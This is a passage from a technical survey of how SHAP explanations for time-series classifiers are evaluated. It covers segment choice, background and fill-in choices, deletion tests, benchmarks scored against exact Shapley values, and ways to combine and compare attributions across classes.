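The second test, AUC Difference, replaces points in the recording with values from another class's average series. It uses the class whose average gets the lowest score for the predicted class. It replaces 4% of the points at a time, starting with those whose attributions have the largest absolute values. It then starts from the other class's average and restores the original points in the same order. The score is the area under the restoration curve minus the area under the deletion curve, and 1 is ideal. Because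 the ranking ignores sign, the test also replaces points with large negative attributions early, although removing them should raise the predicted class's probability.

For most combinations of dataset and classifier, the InterpretTime scores hardly changed with the segmentation method, the background or the replacement values. Segments of equal length usually did as well as those from the other methods or better, and they do not require searching for places to cut the series.

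Papadeas and colleagues also conclude that the number of segments matters more than the method that places them. This is plausible, since the number determines how much computation is needed and how detailed the explanation is, but they report no results that vary it. *Improving the Evaluation and Actionability of Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series* (Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2024) had earlier tested 5, 10, 15 and 20 equal segments per channel, but it averaged the results into one score. Kim and Park offer indirect evidence from a model that forecasts the load on an electrical transformer. When they raised the minimum segment length from 4 to 16 points, their deletion score stayed between 26.5 and 28.9, with the best result at 10.

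### Where the choice mattered

Three combinations stood out, and in each of them the two tests gave different answers:

| Classifier and dataset | AUC Difference | InterpretTime |
|---|---|---|
| MiniRocket, GunPoint | Average background better | Zero background better |
| MiniRocket, MilitaryPress | Average background better | Depends on the replacement values |
| ResNet, KeplerLightCurves | Most segmentations about equal | Depends on the replacement values |

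On GunPoint, Papadeas and colleagues traced the disagreement to InterpretTime. When they replaced points in the order given by the average background, accuracy dipped slightly and then rose again as the noise spread. InterpretTime assumes that accuracy keeps falling, and when it doesn't, the score can be close to zero even if the explanation is good.

On the Kepler data, binary segmentation, information gain and greedy Gaussian segmentation produced very uneven segments. With the zero background, these three methods had lower F-scores than the others when the test replaced values with Gaussian noise. They had higher F-scores when it used the overall average instead. The zero background also scored better when the test used the overall average, while the average background scored better when it used local averages.

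Papadeas and colleagues conclude that the average background was better in the few cases where the choice made a substantial difference. Part of its advantage may arise because AUC Difference also fills in averages. In preliminary tests, a background of several random training examples did marginally better but took much more computation.

Le Nguyen and Ifrim give a more direct reason to distrust zeros. They trained ROCKET, the predecessor of MiniRocket, on 49 two-class datasets and gave it a series of zeros. In 42 cases it gave one class a probability above 0.95, so the zeros were far from neutral. In their test with artificial waves, the cosine similarity between the attributions and the intended answers, where 1 is a perfect match, was −0.17 with zeros, 0.71 with the average series and 0.91 with the full training data.

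Some of that gap comes from how the paper defines the intended answers. They measure each wave against the boundary between the classes, while a zero background measures it against the absence of a signal. The paper's deletion test on real data also replaces values with zeros, so it has the weakness identified there.

### Dividing a segment's value by its length

Both deletion tests need a value for every time point, but SHAP gives one per segment. Suppose a segment of 10 points has an attribution of 0.3 and one of 50 points has 0.5. Copying these values to every point ranks the long segment first and makes the total

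$$10\times0.3+50\times0.5=28$$

although the two segments account for only 0.8 of the score. Dividing each value by the segment's length gives 0.03 per point in the short segment and 0.01 in the long one. The short segment now ranks first and the total is again 0.8.

A test that replaces ten points therefore removes different parts of the series. If credit is spread evenly within segments and effects add, ten points of the long segment contribute 0.1, while the whole short segment contributes 0.3.

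The correction improved the scores in most cases. The gains were largest for the EOG and Kepler data, where segment lengths varied most, while scores for equal-length segments barely changed. Nayebi and colleagues had already used the correction in 2023, although Papadeas and colleagues present it as new.

Dividing by length assumes that every point in a segment contributes equally. If a ten-point spike accounts for all of the long segment's 0.5, those ten points should rank first, but dividing by length ranks them behind the short segment. Anyone comparing the contributions of whole segments should still use the undivided values, 0.5 and 0.3.

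### Evidence for more elaborate segments

Segments of equal length did well against methods that place boundaries where the signal changes. *ShapeX* (2025) objects to these change-point methods because a classifier's evidence does not have to begin or end at such changes. It instead aligns the segments with short patterns, learned from the data, that distinguish the classes.

Kim and Park compared GroupSegment-SHAP with KernelSHAP and four time-series versions of SHAP on human activity, transformer load, ECGs and share prices. GroupSegment-SHAP scored highest on all four datasets in a deletion test that replaced values with averages. On ECGs it scored 0.171, against 0.132 for the next best method and 0.087 for WindowSHAP, though the classifier labelled only 76% of recordings correctly. It took 2.4 seconds per ECG, about ten times as long as WindowSHAP but far less than TimeSHAP's 30 seconds.

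A further experiment on the transformer data separates the effect of the cuts from that of grouping the channels. Within each row, both versions used the same number of players:

| Channels | Cuts where the distribution shifts | Fixed-length windows |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped by dependence | 25.9 | 23.3 |
| Separate | 18.2 | 20.8 |

Cutting the series at shifts helped when the channels were grouped but hurt when they were separate. The result for separate channels agrees with the finding that equal-length segments usually suffice. Grouping the channels made a larger difference than where the cuts were placed, but the grouping has to be selective. Serramazza and colleagues got poor results when they merged all channels into the same segments.

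Kim and Park also planted patterns in artificial data and measured how much each explanation overlapped with the pattern, dividing the area they shared by the total area they covered. GroupSegment-SHAP averaged 0.40 and the next best method 0.32. Kim and Park warn that the test may favour GroupSegment-SHAP because the planted patterns are shaped like its players, the units it scores. A classifier that relies on a single spike in one lead would be harder for the method to explain.

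### When different segmentations score alike

There are several possible reasons why scores differed little between segmentations in the study by Papadeas and colleagues. The simplest is that the segmentations were similar. Papadeas and colleagues report that, except on the Kepler data, the other methods often produced nearly the same segments as equal-length cutting. In that case, we can infer little from the similar scores about segments that are placed very differently.

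The tests may also fail to distinguish good rankings from bad ones. If noise in any tenth of the points makes a classifier fail, every ranking gets almost the same score. *Perturbation Effect*, a study of such tests on time series, finds that a large drop after replacing the highest-ranked points can be misleading unless the test also considers the low-ranked ones. The F-score considers both, but on the Kepler data its ranking of the segmentations changed with the replacement values.

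Average scores can also hide differences between segmentations. Two segmentations can have the same mean score even if each works well on a different half of the recordings. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) criticises evaluations for reporting averages without showing how an explainer performs on individual samples. Performance on individual samples matters to a doctor, who reads one patient's chart at a time.

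The results justify using equal-length segments by default, because the methods that need more computation showed no consistent benefit. But two segmentations can get the same score while highlighting different parts of a recording, so anyone relying on a highlighted region should shift the segment boundaries and check whether it stays in place. Comparing SHAP estimates with exact Shapley values avoids the tests' uncertainty about replacement values, but it can't show which segmentation to use, because each has its own exact values.

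## SHAP scored against exact answers

The first tests of time-series explanations on constructed data used the position of the class pattern as the ground truth. A newer test uses the exact Shapley value of every player.

### Known positions

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, built 70 datasets of series with 50 channels and 50 time steps. They filled each series with random values and chose a block of them to indicate the class. In the basic version, they added 1 to every value in the block for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. An explanation has high precision if the values it ranks highly lie in the block, and high recall if they cover the whole block.

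The ten explainers included Gradient SHAP, DeepLiftSHAP and permutation sampling. They usually identified the right time steps but gave high attributions to almost every channel at those steps, informative or not. The type of neural network affected precision and recall more than the choice of explainer did. Deletion results were a poor guide to precision and recall, because in most cases the explainers whose top-ranked values caused the steepest fall in accuracy when deleted scored lowest on both.

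The explainers may still have been right about the networks, because a network may not need the whole block. If the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 1, the average of three values from the block has the right sign in about 96% of series. The larger blocks cover more than a third of the 2,500 values. A network could use only three values from such a block and still exceed the 95% accuracy that Ismail and colleagues required. A correct explanation of that network would have almost no recall. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that a network might not use every informative value.

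Turbé and colleagues make the same objection and add that a network can detect a shift in the average without learning anything about order in time. Their own series have six channels and 500 time steps. Two randomly chosen channels contain a short burst of a fast wave, and the class depends on whether the sum of the two bursts' frequencies exceeds a threshold. Other channels may contain square waves as a distraction. They trained the networks on partly noisy data and scored the explainers with InterpretTime rather than by overlap with the bursts.

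These are the scores on the constructed series, where a higher number means that replacing the top-ranked points lowered the prediction more:

| Network | Permutation sampling | Gradient SHAP | DeepLiftSHAP | KernelSHAP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.554 | 0.392 | 0.439 | 0.291 | 0.302 |
| Convolutional | 0.757 | 0.673 | 0.717 | 0.335 | 0.312 |
| Transformer | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.800 | 0.362 | 0.407 |

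The test was repeated on ECGs and on recordings from a car component. Permutation sampling came first or tied for first in eight of the nine combinations of network and dataset. KernelSHAP came last of the six explainers in all nine, and in four it did worse than a random ranking. Both methods estimate the same Shapley values, and here both replaced removed values with those of the average series, so the gap must come from the estimation. A likely cause is the number of players. KernelSHAP has to fit a coefficient for each value in a series from a limited sample of coalitions, and the constructed series have 3,000 values.

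Turbé and colleagues also tested whether attributions measure how much each point contributes to the score. If they do, replacing the points that hold half of the positive attribution should cause half of the total fall in the score. No explainer followed this pattern, and the team concluded that attributions work more like a ranking. But exact Shapley values, such as those of the "and" classifier, can break the pattern too, so the test can't distinguish a wrong attribution from a correct one when a model's inputs interact.

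In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) compared SHAP estimates with exact values, but for models that forecast a series instead of classifying it. One test had only 12 players, so they could score all 4,096 coalitions. The ranking from permutation sampling had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the exact ranking, compared with 0.55 for a shortcut that considers only coalitions of related players. For linear forecasting models, they calculated the exact attributions with a formula, and permutation sampling reproduced them. So the estimates can be good once the players and the fill-in are fixed, but these checks don't show how to choose either.

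### Data with known Shapley values

Papillon and colleagues vary both choices in MotionBench-XAI. Its five constructed datasets imitate recordings of body movement, with three coordinates for each joint:

| Dataset | Joints | Time steps | Windows | Cells | Dependence between values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 5 | 16 | 4 | 20 | Weak between joints, fading over time |
| Burr | 5 | 20 | 5 | 25 | The same, with more extreme values |
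| Skeleton | 17 | 16 | 4 | 68 | Strong between joints, fading over time |
| Gait | 17 | 16 | 4 | 68 | None between joints, periodic in time |
| Skeleton and gait | 17 | 16 | 4 | 68 | Strong between joints, periodic in time |

The players are time windows, joints, or cells that each cover one joint in one window. Papillon and colleagues set the class of each series by averaging the first joint's coordinates over the whole series and dividing the averages into three equally common ranges. On each dataset they trained a convolutional network, a Transformer, and a small network that takes only window averages as input.

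Because they designed the distribution, they can calculate the correct fill-in for any coalition. All values average zero, so the marginal game fills in zeros. For the Gaussian data, the conditional game fills in

$$\mathbb{E}[x_h\mid x_o]=\Sigma_{ho}\,\Sigma_{oo}^{-1}\,x_o$$

Here $x_o$ are the visible values and $x_h$ the hidden ones. The matrix $\Sigma_{oo}$ holds the covariances among the visible values, and $\Sigma_{ho}$ those between hidden and visible ones. If a hidden joint usually moves with a visible one, the formula uses the visible joint's position to estimate the hidden one's. The Burr data needs a numerical integral instead. Papillon and colleagues then run the trained classifier on every filled-in coalition and apply Shapley's formula. The result is exact for that classifier, even if it has learned the task badly.

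Exact values can be computed for up to 12 players. The 68 cells form too many coalitions to evaluate, so their "exact" values are estimates from 32,768 sampled coalitions. Two independent estimates still differ slightly.

The main error measure, EC3, is one minus the correlation between the estimated and exact attributions of a series. If the exact values are 0.4, 0.4 and 0, an estimate of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 has an EC3 of about 0.06. Correlation ignores scale, so an estimate of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 has an EC3 of 0 even though its nonzero values are twice the exact ones. Correlation also becomes unstable when the exact values are nearly equal, because small errors then determine the order of the estimates.

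WindowSHAP and TimeSHAP run their own code. All the other methods use the same KernelSHAP regression on the same coalitions and differ only in the fill-in. The regression includes every coalition for windows, and for joints when there are only five. In those cases there is no estimation error, so any gap between these methods comes from the fill-ins.

### Which game the exact values belong to

Earlier benchmarks compared every method with the exact values of the conditional game. Papillon and colleagues compared zero fill-in, which is exact for the marginal game on their data, with the exact values of both games. With windows as players on the Gaussian data, its EC3 is 0.00 against the marginal values and 0.25 against the conditional ones. The attributions are the same in both comparisons, so the 0.25 measures the distance between the two games.

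That distance depends on how the players are defined. In the gait data the joints are independent, so the two games agree when the players are joints, and zero fill-in has an error of 0.00 against both. On the combined skeleton and gait data, with 68 cells as the players, its error against the conditional values is 0.72. Readers therefore most need to know which game produced a chart when the chart is very detailed.

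For this reason, Papillon and colleagues compare each method with the exact values of the game it approximates. They class methods that replace hidden parts of a series with zeros, averages or values copied from other series as marginal, and methods that use a model to generate the hidden parts from the visible part as conditional. This is fairer to each method, but a lower error then only means that a method approximates its own game more accurately.

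WindowSHAP and TimeSHAP also use zeros, but their errors on the three non-periodic datasets range from 0.29 to 0.71. Both compute attributions for their own players, which Papillon and colleagues then sum within each of the four or five windows. Dividing a series differently changes how credit is assigned, so part of the error may come from this conversion.

### Learned fill-ins

A variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate missing values from visible ones, produced the best learned fill-ins. The table compares its EC3 with the EC3 from copying values from other series. The last column in each group gives the EC3 for draws from the true conditional distribution, which is unknown for real data.

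| Players | Dataset | Copied values | Autoencoder | True distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Gaussian | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Windows | Skeleton | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Windows | Burr | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Joints | Gaussian | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Joints | Skeleton | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Joints | Burr | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Cells | Gaussian | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Cells | Skeleton | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
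| Cells | Burr | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The autoencoder had lower errors than copying for windows and joints on all three non-periodic datasets. For cells, it had no advantage on the skeleton and Burr data, where the two methods' errors differed by at most 0.005. That difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the exact values, since two independent estimates for the skeleton cells differed by 0.026, and by 0.118 when they used only 8,192 coalitions.

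A second learned fill-in, a flow model that gradually turns noise into a plausible series, had an error of 0.41 for windows on the Gaussian data, which was worse than copying. A simple formula that assumes Gaussian data had an error of 0.24 there and the lowest error of the practical methods on the Gaussian cells. Papillon and colleagues conclude that generated fill-ins help only if the model behind them describes the data well.

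For windows, however, the autoencoder surprisingly did better than the true distribution it tries to imitate. Each random method averages five draws and runs the classifier once on the result, while the exact values use the average of infinitely many draws. The autoencoder's low error is partly due to its draws being too uniform. They vary less than the true ones, so their average lies closer to the average of infinitely many draws.

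The same noise explains much of the poor result for copied values. Zero fill-in uses the same marginal game without any draws and scores 0.00 for windows. Filling in the training average scores at most 0.05 for any classifier on these three datasets. Papillon and colleagues leave both out of the ranking because they practically reproduce the answer. The autoencoder therefore beat only a noisy version of the marginal game, and someone who wants marginal attributions of this kind could fill in averages instead.

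Standard SHAP software, which averages predictions and not fill-ins, would not approach these exact values even with unlimited draws, unless the classifier responds linearly.

### Windows, joints and cells

On the combined skeleton and gait data, the autoencoder's error was 0.87 with windows as players and 0.22 with joints. Papillon and colleagues take this as their main evidence that the choice of players matters more than the choice of fill-in.

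In a periodic series, each window nearly repeats the others. A hidden window can therefore be inferred from the rest, so the conditional game gives all windows nearly equal credit. The spread of the exact conditional attributions within a series was 0.05 to 0.06 on the two periodic datasets, against 0.12 to 0.15 on the others, which left little variation to correlate. Hiding a joint for the whole series removes more information, and the differences in credit reappear.

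The results for three fill-ins on this dataset show how far the conclusion extends:

| Fill-in | Windows | Joints | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| True conditional distribution | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Copied values | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Copied values did about equally well with all three kinds of player, because the marginal game does not account for the repetition. With windows as players, switching from the autoencoder to copied values reduced the error as much as switching from windows to joints did. The finding therefore applies to the conditional game on periodic data, and a poor fill-in makes the problem much worse. With windows, the error was still 0.22 even when the true distribution was used.

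The class rule may also make SHAP values easier to estimate for joints than for windows. Only the first joint decides the class, so if a classifier has learned this, that joint gets most of the marginal credit, while no single window stands out. An estimate that gives that joint most of the credit already correlates well with the exact values.

An ECG is also roughly periodic, so dividing one into windows and using conditional fill-ins may produce a flat chart even if the classifier depends on every beat. The chart would be correct for conditional fill-ins, but it could easily be mistaken for evidence that the classifier ignores timing.

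### Two scores for real recordings

No one knows the exact marginal or conditional distribution of real recordings, so Papillon and colleagues used two deletion scores for three real datasets: recordings of Parkinson's patients walking, with three grades of severity; ten-second ECGs, either normal or from patients with a heart attack; and five-second sound clips in 50 categories.

Faithfulness correlation measures how well attributions predict the effect of hiding several players together. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) defines it as the correlation between the sum of the hidden players' attributions and the change in the output, with hidden features set to one fixed reference value. PlayerAOPC hides players one after another, starting with the highest attribution, and averages the drop in the output over the steps.

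The "and" classifier shows how faithfulness correlation and PlayerAOPC differ. Its exact attributions of 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for the third player have a faithfulness correlation of 0.82 over all eight coalitions. The correlation is below 1 because hiding A and B together lowers the output no more than hiding either alone. An incorrect chart that assigns the full 0.8 to A has a correlation of 0.58. PlayerAOPC is 0.8 for both charts because it uses only the order of the players, and the output falls as soon as A is hidden.

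On the Parkinson's data, the two scores favoured different fill-ins. With four time windows as players, the results for the two classifiers were:

| Fill-in | Faithfulness, model A | Faithfulness, model B | PlayerAOPC, model A | PlayerAOPC, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.86 | 0.46 | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| Training average | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Copied values | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
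| Autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Flow model | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Copied values had the highest faithfulness for both models, but the training average had the highest PlayerAOPC. The two scores disagreed more when the players were cells. Zeros then had the best faithfulness for model A, 0.89, but a PlayerAOPC of −0.11, which means that hiding the cells ranked as most important raised the probability of the predicted class on average. On the sound clips, copied values had the highest scores on both measures when the players were windows.

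Another weakness of the Parkinson's figures is that they average over three splits of the patients, including one in which the two models classified only 24% and 31% of the test recordings correctly, below the 33% expected from guessing. Both models were nearly perfect in the other two splits, so they passed the benchmark's accuracy requirement overall. SHAP can still describe what a failing model does, but averages that include failing models are weaker evidence about its explanations of working ones.

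### Each method tested with its own fill-in

In these tests, Papillon and colleagues hide players with the same fill-in that produced the attributions. The deletions therefore change along with the explanation.

Suppose hiding A or B lowers the "and" classifier's score from 0.9 to 0.1 with one fill-in, but only to 0.5 with another. The attributions are 0.4, 0.4 and 0 with the first fill-in and 0.2, 0.2 and 0 with the second. Both sets rank the segments identically, but PlayerAOPC is 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second because the first fill-in lowers the classifier's score twice as much.

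Faithfulness correlation is the same for both of these fill-ins, but it depends on whether the effects of hiding A and B add up. They do with a third fill-in, where hiding A or B alone lowers the score to 0.5 and hiding both lowers it to 0.1. The attributions are 0.4, 0.4 and 0, as with the first fill-in, but their faithfulness correlation is 1 instead of 0.82.

Four windows form only 16 coalitions, so every chart compared in the Parkinson's table contains the exact Shapley values for its own fill-in. The faithfulness of 0.96 for copied values means that the effects of copied windows are nearly additive in model A. It isn't evidence that those attributions are more accurate than the autoencoder's, since neither set contains estimation error.

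The ECGs provide a check on PlayerAOPC. Papillon and colleagues tested how well the learned fill-ins reconstruct a hidden player. With one lead hidden, the autoencoder's reconstruction had a correlation of 0.96 with the real signal, partly because four of the twelve standard leads are fixed combinations of two others. With a whole time window hidden in all leads, the correlation was 0.05. Yet for windows the autoencoder had the highest PlayerAOPC, 0.59, compared with at most 0.27 for the other fill-ins. Good reconstruction can't explain that score. More likely, the autoencoder's fill-in disturbed the classifier more, although its ranking of the windows may also have been better. Only a test of all the rankings with one common fill-in could separate these two explanations.

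Zhao and colleagues ran such a test on their forecasting models, using three datasets and three types of model, each trained three times. They made the methods comparable by replacing deleted values with averages for all of them. Rankings by Shapley values, estimated with permutation sampling, did better in 26 of the 27 runs than rankings from hiding each value alone. One reason is that hiding a single value understates its importance when another value carries the same information. But the Shapley values were also computed with averages as fill-ins, which matched the test. The advantage did not persist when deleted values were replaced with conditional ones, so the result depended on the fill-in.

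Image classifiers show the same sensitivity. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) compared three explainers, none of them SHAP, in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*. When they replaced the most important regions first, Integrated Gradients ranked best if the replacements were pieces of training images and worst if a diffusion model generated them. Starting with the least important regions reversed both results. They propose measuring the gap between the most-important-first and least-important-first deletion curves, and report that this gave consistent rankings across 40 ways of hiding parts of an image. This measure might also help with time series, but Papillon and colleagues did not include it.

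Blücher and colleagues also found that the fill-in had a larger effect than the number or shape of the image segments on how quickly predictions broke down. This need not contradict the finding that players matter more than fill-ins, because the two studies measured different things. Blücher and colleagues measured how a classifier reacts to random deletions, while the other study measured the error of the attributions.

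More tests won't necessarily settle which score to trust. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of three existing criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that whoever picks a criterion must justify it by what the explanation is for. Evaluators can also abuse their freedom to choose. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that innocent-looking changes to an evaluation's settings can greatly change how explainers score. As a defence, it proposes ranking explainers over many settings instead of one.

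### Limits of the exact values

The constructed series are small, with at most 17 joints and 20 time steps, while the ECGs have 12 leads and 1,000 time steps. The class rule is an average over one joint, so the benchmark doesn't test patterns that depend on order, such as one wave following another too late. In that respect, the bursts that Turbé and colleagues used are a harder task. Some of the classifiers also learned little. On the gait data, the network that takes window averages as input was right in 39.5% of cases, compared with 33.3% by chance.

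A low error rules out faulty arithmetic and, in the conditional game, a badly wrong fill-in, but even with more data and harder classes it would not show how the network computes its answer. A method could have an EC3 of 0 on both the "and" and the "or" classifier and still leave a reader unable to tell the two classifiers apart.

For the real recordings, Papillon and colleagues explain only the probability of the predicted class. A Parkinson's model with three severity grades has two other outputs for every recording, each with its own attributions.

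## Combining and comparing attributions by class

For a classifier with three classes, SHAP gives each segment three attributions, one for each class's score. If the scores are probabilities, the three attributions add up to zero.

This happens because the probabilities add up to 1 for any input, even a partly hidden one. When a segment joins a coalition, the other classes lose whatever one class gains. A Shapley value averages such changes with the same weights for every class, so for player $i$

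$$\sum_c \phi_i^{(c)}=0$$

where $c$ runs over the classes. The rule follows from linearity, which Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, list among the defining properties of the Shapley value. The attributions for a sum of outputs are the sums of the attributions, and here the sum of the outputs never changes. Estimates obey the rule exactly if all classes share the same sampled coalitions and fill-ins, and only approximately if each class has its own random run. The rule does not apply to classifiers that score each diagnosis separately because a patient can have several at once.

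Suppose a segment's attributions are +0.20 for class A, +0.10 for class B and −0.30 for class C. The segment supports both A and B, and favors A over B by only 0.10. Another segment, with +0.05 for A, −0.15 for B and +0.10 for C, favors A over B by 0.20. On a chart for A alone, the first segment's bar would be four times as long as the second's, even though the second segment separates A from B by twice as much.

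Doddaiah, Parvatharaju and colleagues (2022), in *Class-Specific Explainability for Deep Time Series Classifiers*, describe the same problem in a classifier that chooses between heart attack, cardiac arrest and a normal heartbeat. Separate explanations can highlight much of the same signal for all three. Across five datasets and two types of neural network, the time steps that SHAP highlighted for the predicted class overlapped with those for other classes by 2% to 31%. The researchers' method, DEMUX, penalises overlap while it learns an explanation, and its overlap never exceeded 10%.

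Overlap can be correct, since the first segment above does raise both A and B. DEMUX also beat SHAP in eight of ten comparisons on AUC Difference, the deletion and restoration test described earlier, tied one, and lost the other 0.25 to 0.92. However, the test and DEMUX both take replacement values from a distant cluster of training series, which may favour DEMUX. Doddaiah and colleagues did not try the simpler remedy of subtracting one class's SHAP values from another's.

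### Probabilities, raw scores and differences

With several classes, the softmax function usually converts a neural network's raw scores $z_c$ to probabilities:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Adding the same amount to every raw score leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if the amount differs from one recording to the next. Two networks can therefore give the same probabilities while their raw scores have different attributions. Suppose a segment's raw-score attributions in one network are +1.0 for class A, +0.5 for class B and −1.5 for class C. A second network adds a quantity to all three raw scores, and the segment contributes 2 to that quantity. The attributions become +3.0, +2.5 and +0.5, so the segment now seems to support every class.

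Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, prove that such shifts are possible for a type of heatmap used with image classifiers. The argument also applies to SHAP, by linearity. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an image classifier altered in this way. Its raw-score heatmaps tended to highlight the same corner whatever the class, while its probability heatmaps did not change. *How to Probe* (2025) adds that the shift makes the signs of raw-score attributions hard to interpret.

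Subtracting one class's attributions from another's removes the shift. In both networks, the segment favours A over B by 0.5. This difference has an exact meaning, because

$$z_A-z_B=\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B}$$

But comparing two classes by raw score can give a different result from comparing them by probability. Suppose the segment from the first example is the only player. When it is hidden, the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. When it is visible, they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The difference between the probabilities of A and B grows from 0.2 to 0.3. But A is twice as likely as B in both cases, so if the probabilities come from a softmax, the difference between their raw scores does not change.

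| Output explained | Segment's attribution | Does a common shift in raw scores change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | +0.20 | No |
| Raw score of A | Depends on the network | Yes |
| Probability of A minus probability of B | +0.10 | No |
| Raw score of A minus raw score of B | 0 | No |

The last row is the most relevant for someone choosing between A and B. This segment only rules out C, and the probability that C loses goes to A and B in their existing proportions. For someone who wants to know why the model is confident in A, the probability of A is the better output to explain.

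A class's raw score and its probability can even move in opposite directions. *ECSEL* (2026), which presents a classifier made of equations, shows that a small change in a feature raises a class's probability only if it raises that class's raw score by more than the average change across all classes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose class A has a probability of 0.2 and class B has 0.8, and a change raises A's raw score at a rate of 1 and B's at a rate of 2. The weighted average is 1.8, so A's probability falls although its raw score rises.

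### Explaining all the probabilities together

Noé and colleagues replace the separate charts with one quantity per player, which they call a Shapley composition. It consists of the factors by which the player multiplies the class probabilities, averaged over all orders and rescaled to add up to 1. In the one-player example, the segment multiplies the probabilities of A and B by 1.5 and that of C by 0.25. Rescaling gives 0.46 for A, 0.46 for B and 0.08 for C. The segment therefore counts against C but does not favor A over B or B over A. A player with no effect has equal shares for all classes.

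Noé and colleagues object that explaining each class separately ignores the relations between probabilities. Adding up the players' attributions one by one can also give a running total below 0 or above 1, even though the total is supposed to be a probability. Noé and colleagues prove that Shapley compositions are the only attributions that satisfy Shapley's rules of linearity, symmetry and efficiency when probabilities combine by multiplication. Symmetry means that players with identical effects get identical attributions, and efficiency is the counterpart of local accuracy.

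For a softmax classifier, ordinary SHAP contains the same information as the composition. The logarithms of a player's composition are, up to a constant, its raw-score attributions minus their average over all classes. The composition is easier to read as a statement about all the classes, but, like log-odds, it gives great weight to changes in small probabilities. Besides the proof, the evidence consists of small examples with flower measurements and handwritten digits, which Noé and colleagues describe as simple proofs of concept.

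*Explaining Probabilistic Models with Distributional Values* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) records changes of class instead. It treats the classifier's output as a random draw from the class probabilities and compares the draws with a player hidden and visible. Both draws use the same random noise, so only the player can change the result. Taken over all coalitions, these comparisons give the probability that the player switches the draw from any given class to any other. In the one-player example, the segment switches the draw from C to A with probability 0.2 and from C to B with probability 0.1, and has no effect with probability 0.7.

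These distributional values also show effects that cancel out in a Shapley value. Suppose a classifier gives a recording probability 1 of being abnormal if exactly one of two segments is visible, and probability 0 otherwise. Revealing a segment switches the label to abnormal if the other segment is hidden, and back to normal if the other is visible. SHAP gives both segments 0, while their distributional values show that each segment changes the label every time it is revealed.

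Franceschi and colleagues ranked the features of an iris flower classifier in two ways, by the probability of any switch and by the sum of absolute SHAP values over the classes. The rankings differed for about 80% of the training examples, and about a third of those differences involved the top feature. The choice of ranking therefore matters, but the comparison doesn't show which is better. Their larger case studies use images and language models, not time series. Switch probabilities also take up more space than SHAP values, since eleven classes allow 110 different switches per player.

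### Averages over many series

People often average the attributions of many recordings to describe how a classifier treats a whole class. The table shows how averaging affects one segment's attribution in four situations. In the third, a pattern with an attribution of +0.4 is equally likely to fall in any of ten segments.

| Attribution in individual recordings | Mean | Mean absolute value | Standard deviation |
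|---|---|---|---|
| +0.4 in half, −0.4 in half | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| +0.4 in all | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| +0.4 in a tenth, 0 in the rest | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 0 in all | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, opposite values cancel, so the mean makes the segment look irrelevant. Taking absolute values prevents this but removes the direction, so the first two rows look the same. In the third row, both kinds of average spread the pattern over all ten segments, and the chart is nearly flat although every recording contains a strong pattern. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* gives a similar example for combining two explainers. One assigns importance only to the first feature and the other only to the second, but their average assigns importance to both.

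Reporting the standard deviation as well as the mean distinguishes all four rows. Medians and quartiles are less sensitive to extreme values, but in the third row they are all zero, so they don't show the pattern. Plotting the individual recordings would show it. A standard deviation across recordings is different from the variation that Franceschi and colleagues measure, which is between coalitions within one recording.

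Franceschi and colleagues say that the sum of absolute attributions across classes has no clear interpretation. When the outputs are probabilities, the sum also double-counts probability that moves from one class to another. For example, attributions of +0.20 for class A, +0.10 for B and −0.30 for C give a sum of 0.60, although only 0.30 of probability moved from C to A and B.

### Choosing which recordings to group

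The average also depends on which recordings belong to the group. Suppose a test set contains 100 recordings of class A. The classifier recognises 80 of them and labels the other 20 as B. It also labels 20 recordings of B as A. One segment has these average attributions for A's score:

| Group | Recordings | Average attribution |
|---|---|---|
| True class A | 100 | +0.20 |
| Predicted class A | 100 | +0.30 |
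| A, correctly recognised | 80 | +0.30 |
| A, mistaken for B | 20 | −0.20 |
| B, mistaken for A | 20 | +0.30 |

Grouping attributions by true class shows how the classifier handles recordings that belong to class A, but it mixes correctly classified recordings with misclassified ones. Grouping by predicted class shows what supports the label A when the classifier predicts it. That group contains only recordings with a high score for A, so the attributions tend to be positive.

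When the recordings are split by whether the classifier was correct, the segment counts against A in the missed cases and supports A as strongly in the false alarms as in the correct cases. For a mistake, the most useful output to explain is the difference between the scores for the predicted class and the true class, because the classifier chose wrongly between those two.

### Radio signals grouped by type

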